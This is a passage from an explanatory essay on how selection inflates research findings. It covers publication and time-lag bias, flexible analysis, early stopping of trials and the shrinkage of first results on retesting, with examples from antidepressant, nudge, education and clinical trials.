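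The reversal is a prediction from this model, so it doesn't prove that the coaching programme is better. It also depends on which trials count as comparable. Many phonics trials use narrow tests that closely match what the pupils were taught, and such trials tend to show larger effects. An estimate of 0.43 would look less unusual among them and need less adjustment. Simpson thinks the foundation's other trials are the better comparison, because they share features that make effects smaller, such as broader tests and more varied groups of pupils. This is reasonable, but an expert in phonics teaching might choose a different comparison and get a different ranking.

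### From small trials to large ones

Researchers often test many ideas in small pilots and put the most promising into large trials. Drug developers, for example, run phase II trials to look for signs that drugs work, then use the results to decide which drugs enter the larger phase III trials meant to confirm that they work.

If the school authority ran a very large trial of the programme that did best in its ten small trials, the estimated gain would fall from 5.4 to 2.7 points on average. The programme might seem to work less well on a larger scale, even if its effect had not changed.

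The drop is larger when the selection is stricter. Suppose the authority instead gives a large trial to every programme with an estimated gain above 4 points. About 19% of programmes qualify, with an average estimate of 5.2 points and an average true gain of 2.6. If it requires only an estimate above zero, 81% qualify, and their average estimate of 2.7 points is much closer to their average true gain of 2.1.

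*Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* notes that Hughes and Pocock warned more than 30 years ago that decision rules in clinical trials can lead to overestimates when a trial gives an early positive result. The paper puts the failure rate of phase III trials at about 45%. Inflated phase II results probably contribute to these failures, since they let weak drugs into phase III and encourage companies to make phase III trials too small. But we can't tell from the failure rate how much they contribute, because a phase III trial can also fail through bad luck or because a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't help patients live longer.

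The US Food and Drug Administration approved the cancer drug olaratumab on the basis of first-stage results. According to *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, a phase II trial in soft tissue sarcoma found a significant improvement in survival, although the trial was mainly designed to test a different outcome. The phase III trial was negative, and the drug was withdrawn.

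To see how typical this is, researchers have matched phase II cancer trials with later phase III trials of the same treatments. In one set of 43 phase III trials in advanced solid tumours, 81% had lower response rates (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) than the phase II trials before them. But in a comparison of 81 matched sets (252 trials), response rates were on average only 4.2 percentage points lower in phase III, and median survival was only 0.3 months shorter.

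So the average drop in cancer trials may be quite small, although individual results varied widely. In the larger comparison, changes in response rate ranged from a fall of 47 percentage points to a rise of 47. These figures are also an imperfect test of the optimizer's curse, because they measure how well treated patients did without comparing them to a control group. Enrolling healthier patients in phase III could therefore hide a drop in the drug's estimated benefit.

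In education, the true effect may also change between stages. Simpson points out that pilots often involve carefully chosen pupils and tests that closely match the teaching, while later trials use ordinary schools, more varied pupils and national tests. He would therefore expect effects to shrink even if every programme went on to a large trial, and to shrink further because only the promising ones do. Researchers who follow only the promising programmes can't separate these two causes. They could if they also ran large trials of some programmes with disappointing pilots, but few funders would want to pay for those trials.

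## Which results are published, and which are published first

The school authority in these examples could see every trial, but in practice it would have to search the published literature. The Cochrane review *Time to publication for results of clinical trials* concludes that only half of all trials are published. Trials with positive results are more likely to be published, and they tend to be published sooner.

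**Publication bias** occurs when a study's results affect whether, or how soon, it is published. Hopewell, Loudon and colleagues (2009), in *Publication bias in clinical trials due to statistical significance or direction*, include authors' decisions as well as journals'. A disappointing trial goes unpublished whether the researcher decides it isn't worth writing up or an editor rejects it. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, credits the psychologist Robert Rosenthal with naming this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In Rosenthal's worst case, nothing in a field works, journals print the 5% of studies that reach significance by chance, and the other 95% stay in filing cabinets.

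Researchers may also publish only some of a study's results. In a tutoring trial, for example, they might measure reading, spelling and attendance but report only the outcome that improved.

### Why the earliest published results are the most inflated

An earlier version of *Time to publication for results of clinical trials* found that trials with null or negative results took just over a year longer to be published, on average, than trials with positive ones. Researchers call this **time-lag bias**.

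Publishing significant trials first can inflate early estimates even if every trial eventually appears. Suppose that 12 teams finish 225-pupil tutoring trials in the same month, and that the true gain is again 2 points. About two of the trials will be significant and average about 5 points, while the other ten average 1.4. If the significant trials appear after one year and the rest after two, anyone who pools the published trials during the second year will get an average gain of about 5 points, compared with 2 once all 12 have appeared.

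In a field that keeps running trials, the inflation fades more gradually. If another 12 trials finished every year, the pooled estimate would be about 5 points after the first year of publication, 2.4 after the second, 2.2 after the third and 2.1 after the fifth. It would never reach 2, because each year's significant results would be published a year before the rest. The published estimates would show a decline effect even though tutoring worked equally well throughout and every result was eventually published.

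The early years matter because people make decisions during them. In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) warns that publication lag can distort a literature long enough for a drug to gain market share.

Not every study finds that negative results are published later. Jefferson (2016) found no significant difference between positive and negative results in the time from completion to publication for 208 trials in four leading medical journals. The median was 431 days. But the sample leaves out negative trials that several journals rejected before a minor one accepted them, as well as those that nobody submitted, so it may not reflect what happens to a typical trial.

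### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

To measure publication bias directly, researchers need a list of all trials, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for the drugs it reviews. Companies must register every trial with the FDA if they intend to use it to support an application, specify in advance how they will analyse the data, and report the results of that analysis.

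For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

The FDA considered 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and journals published all but one of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in Turner and colleagues' opinion, made them look positive, and only three were published as unsuccessful. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would therefore have seen positive results reported in 48 of them (94%).

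The antidepressants' average effect size was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs beat placebo on average, so publication bias exaggerated a real benefit in this case.

Both missing trials and misleading reports contributed to the inflation. According to the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way journals reported the rest raised it from 0.37 to 0.41. This split is approximate, but it suggests that finding every missing trial would have removed a little over half of the inflation. The comparison doesn't show whether companies never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them.

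In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, companies had to register most trials publicly.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
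| Positive according to the journals | 94% | 71% |
| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% comes from the later paper, which counts one more accurately reported trial than the original did.)

The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, but the improvement varied by drug. For the two newest drugs, the journals reported every trial accurately. For vilazodone, five negative trials were never published. Its published effect was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data, a larger proportional increase than for any of the 12 older drugs. Two negative trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a joint article, where a different method of handling patients who dropped out made the combined result significant.

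With only four drugs, one company's decisions can change the average a lot. The figure also depends on which doses are included. When Turner and colleagues included only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared. But they point out that this restriction favours successful results, because the FDA approves doses partly based on how well they did in the trials.

### Nudges in journals and in government

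A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a timely reminder, that leaves people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published trials of nudges with trials by two "nudge units" that work with American federal agencies and city governments. The units kept a record of every trial they ran, whatever the result, and most of these trials had never appeared in an academic paper.

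In 26 trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting vaccinated, by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by the nudge units, which involved 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

The journal trials show clear signs of selection. Many of them tested several nudges at once, so DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant result in each trial. This result was within one standard error above the significance threshold in nine trials, but within one standard error below it in only two. Using a model, they estimate that academic trials without a significant result are a tenth as likely to be published as those with one.

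The journal trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge, compared with 10,006 in the units' trials. Selecting for significant results inflates the average effect more when trials are small. The 16 unit trials that became academic papers had an average effect of 0.97 points, no higher than the rest. This would be expected of trials large enough to detect small effects, although 16 is a small sample.

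Under the model, academics' average would have been 3.9 points instead of 8.7 if they had published every trial. Publication bias would then account for 4.8 points of the 7.3-point gap between the two groups, or about two-thirds. DellaVigna and Linos put the share at 60–70% in the text and about 70% in the abstract, and attribute most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

That share is very uncertain because the estimate of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.6 points. Publication bias would explain only about 15% of the gap at the top of this range and all of it at the bottom.

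The two explanations are also hard to separate. When DellaVigna and Linos adjusted only for the type of nudge and the outcome it targeted, the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 2.4. When they adjusted only for the trials' statistical power, it disappeared. These adjustments overlap because some types of nudge showed large effects and were also tested in small trials. In the journals, nudges delivered in person raised take-up by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 3.8 for nudges by email. Personal contact is expensive, which tends to keep trials small, and the units used it for only two of their 241 nudges. In-person nudges may work better, or their estimates may be more inflated because their trials are smaller.

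The evidence that publication bias inflated the published average is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. DellaVigna and Linos add that the units did not test exactly the same nudges as the academics, so their data can't show how many of the published successes came from luck and how many from unusually good ideas.

In a survey, the median academic predicted that the units' trials would show an average effect of 4 points, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95. The academics may have relied on published studies, which made nudges look more effective than they are.

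### When the second study is also extreme

Journals want favourable results, but once a striking claim is in print, they also want studies that contradict it. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005), in *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, suspected that the most extreme results on both sides of a question would therefore appear early. This is the Proteus phenomenon mentioned earlier, which they named after the Greek god who kept changing his shape.

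They tested the idea on 44 meta-analyses of links between genes and diseases, and on 37 meta-analyses of randomised trials for comparison. For each topic, they added the studies in order of publication and noted when the most and least favourable results appeared.

In 22 genetics topics, the most favourable result was already present at the first comparison between studies, while the least favourable was present in only 10. At the next comparison, the least favourable result appeared in 15 topics and the most favourable in 5. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found no such sequence in the randomised trials. They suggest that the difference is partly because geneticists can often test a new claim quickly using data they already have, while a clinical trial may take years.

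The term has since acquired a looser meaning. MinnPost's *Mayo Clinic* (2018), for example, applies it to early clinical trials whose positive results later trials fail to match. Early trials can overstate benefits, but the original study did not find the rapid swing from one extreme to the other in clinical trials.

The second study published can be very misleading. Suppose ten teams each run a 225-pupil tutoring trial and the true gain is 2 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 5 points and the lowest about −1. If a journal prints the highest first and then the lowest, because the lowest makes the best rebuttal, readers will see one trial in which tutoring appears to help a great deal and another in which it appears to do slight harm. They may argue about what the second team did differently, even though all ten trials measured the same effect and the two results differ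 only by chance.

The average of the two published estimates is correct in this example, but only because the selection is equally strong in both directions. If the rebuttal were just the first disappointing result, the average would still be too high. The other eight trials would be a better guide. Ioannidis writes that later studies usually fall between the two extremes.

A reader should therefore ask whether the second study would have been published if it had agreed with the first. This is more likely for a large trial that researchers announced in advance than for a quick analysis of existing data.

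Ioannidis describes a case in which the confusion lasted more than a decade. In 1994 the cover of *Nature* announced the discovery of an osteoporosis gene, based on a study of a few hundred people which claimed that variants of the gene explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. The team later corrected a laboratory error and reported a weaker link. Over 100 mostly small studies followed, and several meta-analyses of the published results concluded that the link was real. Then a very large study found a significant link in the opposite direction. Finally, a collaboration with about 100 times as many participants as the original study found no link, which meant that both the original claim and its reversal were wrong.

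### When small studies find larger effects for good reasons

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so reviewers often look for signs of missing studies in a **funnel plot**. Each study is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, so the largest studies are at the top. If every study measures the same effect and none is missing, the dots form a symmetrical upside-down funnel, because the estimates from small studies vary more than those from large ones. If small studies with disappointing results were never published, one bottom corner of the funnel will be emptier than the other.

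According to *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011), a lopsided funnel plot shows only a **small-study effect**, which means that smaller studies tend to show larger benefits. This can happen for several reasons, so reviewers are mistaken when they treat the plot as proof of publication bias, as they often do.

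A funnel plot can be lopsided even when every result is correct and none is missing. One reason is that small early trials may enrol sicker patients, who have more to gain. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of dying by a quarter. It will save 10 in every 100 patients in a small trial where the risk is 40%, but only 2 in every 100 in a large trial where the risk is 8%. Plotting the results as risk ratios would make this funnel symmetrical again. Another reason is that staff may deliver a treatment more thoroughly in a small trial. A programme's inventor can train three tutors personally, but probably not 300.

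Small trials may show larger benefits than large ones for several reasons, which lead to different conclusions about a treatment. If the small trials' results are inflated, they should carry less weight for all patients. If the small trials enrolled sicker patients, they may be the best guide to treating such patients. If they delivered the treatment better, the treatment can work but must be delivered well on a larger scale. Small trials also tend to be less rigorous, and flaws in their methods can exaggerate benefits even if every trial is published.

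Magnesium as a treatment for heart attacks is a well-known example. A meta-analysis of small trials found that it reduced deaths, but the very large ISIS-4 trial found no benefit. The funnel plot is clearly lopsided. But many of the small trials with favourable estimates were not statistically significant, and selection for significant results should have kept them from being published. Sterne and colleagues therefore doubt that publication bias fully explains the pattern. They think it plausible that the small trials had flawed methods, or that magnesium seemed to help only before treatments such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs became routine. A later trial that added magnesium to these treatments also found no effect on deaths.

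The example also shows that the result can depend on how the analyst pools the trials. If the analyst assumes that all the trials measure the same effect, ISIS-4 gets 90% of the weight and the benefit disappears. If the analyst instead allows the true effect to vary between trials, the small trials get more weight and magnesium appears to save lives. The second method gives more influence to the trials most likely to be biased, although it may sound more cautious.

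To help distinguish between these explanations, reviewers can mark on the plot where results become significant. If the gap is among nonsignificant results, publication bias is a likely cause. If the missing studies would have had significant results, or results their authors wanted, the gap probably has another cause. Sterne and colleagues advise against using formal tests for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because the tests can then seldom distinguish a real pattern from chance. The tests are therefore of little use for a new treatment with only a few trials.

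A funnel plot can also be symmetrical when many trials are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plotted the published trials of the 12 older antidepressants and found no sign of larger benefits in the smaller trials for any drug, although nearly a third of the trials were missing. The unpublished trials were about the same size as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients, so their absence did not leave a gap among the small trials.

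## Flexible analysis and stopping early

Selection also happens inside trials, so publishing every trial would not remove all of it. The data from one tutoring trial can yield dozens of estimates, and readers usually see only a few. In **flexible analysis**, researchers choose outcomes, subgroups, exclusions or models after seeing the data. If they report the most favourable estimate, it will tend to be too high for the same reason as the highest estimate from ten reading programmes, even though all the trial's estimates come from the same pupils.

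### Many estimates from one trial

In the 225-pupil trial, tutoring raises reading scores by 2 points and the standard error is 2 points. The researchers first have to decide which outcome to report. Suppose they give three reading tests on the same scale, tutoring has the same true effect on each, and the chance errors have a correlation of 0.5. The highest of the three estimated gains will average 3.2 points. With N such tests, the highest estimate is too high by an average of e(N) × s × √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the errors, so adding a test that nearly duplicates another increases the overstatement only slightly.

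**Outcome switching** occurs when researchers report a main outcome that was not the main outcome in their plan. Readers can detect it only by comparing the report with the plan, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressant trials using the FDA's files.

Choosing a subgroup can inflate the estimate more, because each subgroup is smaller than the whole trial. If the pupils come from four equally large year groups, the estimate for each has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the four estimates will average 6.1 points, even if tutoring works equally well in every year group.

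Researchers may also exclude some of the data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reviewed how about 30 psychology articles handled extreme reaction times. Some researchers dropped responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others dropped those faster than 300. The cutoff for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the best result.

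The researchers next choose which covariates to adjust for. A covariate is a characteristic, such as age or family income, that may affect the outcome regardless of the treatment. The researchers also choose a statistical model. They might subtract each pupil's starting score from the final score, or treat the starting score as a covariate. They can also choose whether to report results from the end of the year or from a follow-up a year later.

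Three outcomes, five groups of pupils (all pupils together, or one of four year groups) and two options for each of the other four choices would give 240 possible estimates. Many would be very similar, so the best would be much less inflated than the best of 240 separate trials. But the researchers would still have many chances to find a favourable one.

### Four common choices

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with 20 people in each group and a treatment that had no effect. A single fixed test would give a significant result 5% of the time. They counted how often at least one result was significant when the researcher had some freedom to depart from that test.

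| What the researcher can do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three versions of the experiment and drop one | 12.6% |
| Combine the first three | 30.9% |
| Combine all four | 60.7% |

These false positives would look like substantial effects. In a simple comparison of two groups of 20, the difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant.

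The 60.7% applies to a researcher who tries every option in the table. It isn't the share of published findings that are false. Some researchers try fewer of these options, while others have options that Simmons and colleagues left out, such as excluding participants or measuring more than two outcomes.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how convincing such a result can look. They reported that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger after listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after a control song. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and every statement in the report was true.

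They then disclosed that they had tested 34 students and dropped those who heard a third song. They had analysed the data after roughly every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked about a dozen other things, including the students' political orientation and their mothers' ages, but adjusted only for their fathers' ages. Without that adjustment, the difference was smaller and far from significant (p = 0.33).

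### When researchers run only one analysis

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this problem can arise even when researchers analyse their data only once. A researcher may choose a sensible analysis after looking at the data. If different data would have led them to a different sensible analysis, chance had more than one way to produce a significant result.

Suppose tutoring has no effect, and a researcher notices that the difference between tutored and untutored pupils looks larger among boys than among girls. She remembers a theory that boys respond more to individual attention, so she tests the effect only on boys. If the girls had shown the larger difference, she would have remembered a theory about girls. She runs one test, but her chance of a significant result is nearly 10%, the same as if she had tested both groups and reported the more significant result.

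Gelman and Loken see this pattern in a well-known study by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen, but not of other pictures. Bem and his colleagues replied that they had predicted the result for erotic pictures from earlier research and had not searched the data for it. Gelman and Loken accept this account of Bem's motives but argue that his general hypothesis could have fitted many other results. If students had done worse than chance on erotic pictures, for instance, he could have said that arousal interfered with their abilities.

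Gelman and Loken defend criticising researchers for analyses they never ran. They argue that a p-value depends on how the researcher would have analysed different data, so nobody can calculate one without knowing this. Their argument is convincing as a general point about p-values, but it is harder to apply to a particular paper because outsiders can only guess what the researchers would have done.

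### The SCORE robustness study

Researchers can get better evidence by giving the same data to several analysts and comparing their answers. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this for 100 claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports the results. At least five analysts received each claim and its data, and each analyst used the method they thought best. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

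The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses. They found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed with it for 80.

These figures suggest that disagreement was concentrated in certain claims. If every reanalysis had been 74% likely to agree, all five analysts would have agreed on only about 22 claims.

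The size of the effect was less stable than the conclusion. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% gave one within 0.20. On the tutoring trial's scale, 0.20 standard deviations is 3 points, which is more than the true gain.

The new estimates also tended to be smaller. The average fell from 0.73 standard deviations in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. Chance differences between samples can't explain the drop, because the analysts used the original data. The original authors may have chosen favourable analyses, although Aczel and colleagues note that the new analysts may have leaned towards smaller effects.

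Journals could also have produced the gap, even if no author chose an analysis for its result. If every author picked one reasonable method in advance and journals accepted only papers with significant results, the published papers would come disproportionately from authors whose method happened to give a large estimate. SCORE chose claims that rested on a significant result, so this selection affects its sample. Aczel and colleagues expect that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the data, would shrink the gap but leave most of the disagreement between analysts.

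The original conclusions held up better for experiments than for observational studies, in which researchers do not control who receives a treatment. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims but for less than a third of the observational ones. This is mildly reassuring about randomised trials, which usually leave fewer decisions to the analyst. Larger samples did not seem to help, probably because they reduce chance error but not differences between methods. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no closer to the original results.

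The study may understate how much results depend on the analyst. Its organisers excluded papers if they couldn't obtain the data or if an attempt to reproduce the original result had failed. The analysts also saw the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods. It could also overstate this, since some analysts may have looked for a different answer because it would be more interesting, and some may have made mistakes.

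An analysis that holds up in the original data can still fail in new data. SCORE's separate replications with new participants or records succeeded for 49% of 164 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

### Stopping at a random high

Researchers who check their results as the data come in can also choose when to stop. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests for significance at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people per group, and stops as soon as the result is significant. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. The rate would be 23% for five tests on separate data, but here each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar. If the researcher starts at 10 people per group and tests again after every additional one, the rate is 22%. Simmons and colleagues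 cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop based on interim results.

In medicine, an independent committee often reviews a trial's interim results. If a drug seems to save lives, its members may feel obliged to stop the trial so that patients in the control group can have the drug too. But the estimated benefit fluctuates as data accumulate, especially early on, when there are few patients. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a large study of such trials, explains that stopping rules tend to end a trial at a "random high".

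A good stopping rule prevents the extra false positives by requiring stronger evidence at the interim analyses. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule, a trial with one interim analysis halfway through can stop early only if the estimate is at least about 2.78 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%.

However, the rule does not correct the estimate. Halfway through the 225-pupil tutoring trial, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the trial can stop only if the estimated gain exceeds 7.9 points. This happens about 2% of the time, and the estimates from the stopped trials average 8.9 points, more than four times the true gain. Early stopping is much less misleading in large trials. About half of the 3,600-pupil trials stop halfway, and their estimates average 2.5 points.

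### Stopped trials compared with completed ones

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same 63 questions. The relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome in the treatment group divided by the risk in the control group. On average, it was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the completed ones. So if the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

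The gap was largest when the stopped trials recorded few events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, trials with a formal stopping rule did not have significantly smaller gaps than trials without one.

The comparison drew letters to the journal, including one from Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010). A central objection to such comparisons is that they are themselves selective. Removing the trials that stopped early removes many of the highest estimates, so the estimates from the completed trials tend to be too low. In the 3,600-pupil example, the stopped trials average 2.5 points and the completed ones 1.7. Compared with the completed trials, the stopped estimates look about 50% too high, but they are really about 27% too high. Pooling all the trials, weighted by number of pupils,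 gives exactly 2 points.

Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones. The ratio of relative risks was then 0.85, making the apparent gap more than 40% smaller. But they studied only questions on which at least one trial had stopped early, so even the combined estimates were probably too favourable. The average overestimate therefore probably lies between the two ratios.

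Two other kinds of selection affect the comparison. Bassler and colleagues had to leave out 126 stopped trials because they found no matching completed trials. Some of those treatments may have worked so well that nobody wanted to test them again, in which case the sample overrepresents treatments with doubtful benefits and makes the gap look too large. Publication bias would make the gap look too small if journals rejected completed trials with disappointing results.

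Other critics argued that early stopping does little harm when a treatment really works well. Bassler and colleagues cite a simulation by Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn, which found only small differences between early and final results when the true effect was large. They also quote the statistician Steven Goodman, who pointed out that stopping early doesn't prove a particular estimate wrong. Bassler and colleagues agree, but add that nobody knows whether the estimate is close to the truth either, and that their own findings suggest it often isn't. They object that the critics did not address treatments whose true effect is small or absent.

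Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and set the true effects themselves, which avoided the problem of finding a fair comparison. They consulted eight experienced drug reviewers, who expected half of new drugs to have no effect and 5% to do harm. Liu and Garrison based the trials' size and length on a real trial of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and applied the O'Brien–Fleming rule halfway through.

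In the trials that stopped early, the median estimated reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. These medians imply a ratio of relative risks of about 0.74, close to what Bassler and colleagues found. When Liu and Garrison ran trials of the same kind to their planned end, the significant results still overstated the reduction in risk, but by a median of about 5 percentage points instead of 15. Fewer than 1% of the stopped trials tested a harmful drug, so early stopping mostly exaggerated real benefits.

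Raising the stopping threshold from 2 to 3 standard errors barely changed the overestimate, probably because a larger share of the drugs that passed the stricter threshold worked well. The number of events mattered much more, and Liu and Garrison suggest waiting for at least 250 before relying on the estimate. The 250 figure depends on their assumptions about cardiovascular drugs. When they assumed that fewer drugs work, the median overestimate rose to 24 percentage points.

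A committee that waits for more events gets a better estimate of the drug's benefit, but if the drug works, patients in the control group go without it for longer. Bassler and colleagues argue that committees also have a duty to future patients. There may be millions of them, and they need to know how large the benefit is to weigh it against side effects and cost.

### Evaluators with something to gain

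The people who decide how to analyse a trial, or when to stop it, often benefit from a favourable result. Bassler and colleagues note that investigators and funders, especially drug and device manufacturers, have an interest in stopping as soon as an important difference appears. Journals also have an interest in publishing such results. In Bassler and colleagues' sample, five leading medical journals published 68% of the trials stopped early but only 30% of the completed ones.

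However, their data don't show that commercial funding makes early stopping more likely. Among the trials that reported their funding, for-profit organisations funded 53% of the stopped trials and 56% of the completed ones. This is weak evidence, because more than a third of the completed trials did not report who funded them.

The developer of an education programme may commission its evaluation. A tutoring company could give its trial the same advantages as a small pilot, such as a test closely matched to its lessons and tutors it has trained itself. These choices could raise the estimated gain even if an outside statistician analysed the data perfectly.

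A higher average effect in developers' evaluations would not prove bias, since developers might pay mainly to evaluate their better programmes. A fairer comparison would use developer-commissioned and independent trials of the same programme, with similar pupils and the same test. Any remaining gap could still come from better delivery in the developer's trial, which independent analysts could not detect by reanalysing its data.

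## How much first results have shrunk on retesting

Selection should make first results shrink on retesting, but we can't predict by how much from theory alone. Researchers estimate the shrinkage by matching early studies with later ones on the same question. Their estimates depend heavily on which early studies they start from and what they compare them with.

### Highly cited clinical studies

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures that leading medical journals published between 1990 and 2003 and that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that the intervention worked. For each of those 45, he looked for other studies of similar or larger size, or with a better design.

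Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 studies (16%), finding the intervention ineffective. Another 7 (16%) had found stronger effects than later studies did. Their interventions still seemed to work, but they reduced risk by at most half as much as first reported, or their benefits were short-lived or limited to certain patients or hospitals. Later studies replicated the results of another 20 (44%), and 11 (24%) remained largely unchallenged.

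In total, 14 studies did not fully hold up when retested. That is 31% of the 45 studies, but 41% of the 34 that were retested, and neither is clearly the right figure. Ioannidis notes that some of the studies not retested may have been so convincing that repeating them seemed unethical, while retests of others may still have been under way.

Five of the six non-randomised studies were later contradicted or found to have overstated the effect, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Later research contradicted only three of the randomised trials outright, and one of those had measured only blood markers of heart disease, not the disease itself.

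The best-known contradiction concerns hormone therapy after menopause. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed about 48,000 women, found 44% fewer coronary events among those taking hormones. The Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, found that the hormones increased coronary events by 29%. Chance error is small in a study of 48,000 people, so selecting for statistically significant results can't have caused much of this gap. A more likely cause is that the women who took hormones differed in other ways from those who didn't.

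Among the randomised trials, those whose results were later contradicted or found to be too strong were smaller, with a median of 624 participants compared with 2,165 for the rest. In a trial of 200 patients, an antibody almost halved deaths from a type of blood poisoning. A trial more than ten times as large found 11% more deaths with the antibody, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two trials of about 400 and 500 patients found that stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, cut the need for repeat procedures by 31% and 42%. A later meta-analysis of almost 10,000 patients found a reduction of about 10%.

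Ioannidis has a category for effects that shrank on retesting but none for effects that grew. A study whose effect doubled would count as replicated, and chance alone would put some studies in the "initially stronger" group. He acknowledges that chance could explain many of the differences in effect size.

He also checked whether highly cited studies were less reliable than others by matching each one with a less-cited article of the same design from the same journal and year. Later research cast doubt on ten of these 49 articles, a share not significantly different from that of the highly cited group. But leading journals had selected the comparison articles too, so the result doesn't show how ordinary research would have fared.

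da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, did a similar analysis of more recent studies and got a more reassuring answer. They found 89 studies of interventions with more than 2,000 citations, of which 24 had a suitable later study. They counted a result as replicated if its confidence interval overlapped with the later one and, where the original was significant, the later result was also significant in the same direction. By this test, 20 of the 24 (83%) replicated. The average ratio of original to later effects was 1.03, where 1 means no shrinkage.

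But 24 studies are too few to rule out substantial shrinkage. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.88 to 1.21. If the original trials had found a 30% cut in risk, a ratio of 1.03 would mean the later studies found a cut of about 28%, and a ratio of 1.21 would mean they found a cut of 15%.

The higher replication rate also doesn't show that clinical research has improved. In the preprint, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2022) compare their results with Ioannidis's after removing his observational studies, since none of their 24 studies was observational. Of the retested studies left in his sample, 67% held up on both statistical significance and effect size. Judged on significance alone, 87% held up, the same percentage as in their own sample.

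Their test of effect size was also looser than his. One stent trial passed even though the reduction in repeat procedures fell from 61% to 34% on retesting. They accepted only close matches as replications, so they have no results for the other 65 studies.

### The first two trials of a treatment

A highly cited study is not necessarily the first on its question. *Treatment Effect in Earlier Trials of Patients With Chronic Medical Conditions* (Alahdab, Farah and colleagues, 2018) looked directly at the order of publication. It took 70 meta-analyses of drugs and devices, with 930 randomised trials between them, and counted how many had the largest effect or the greatest heterogeneity (disagreement between results beyond what chance would produce) in the first two trials.

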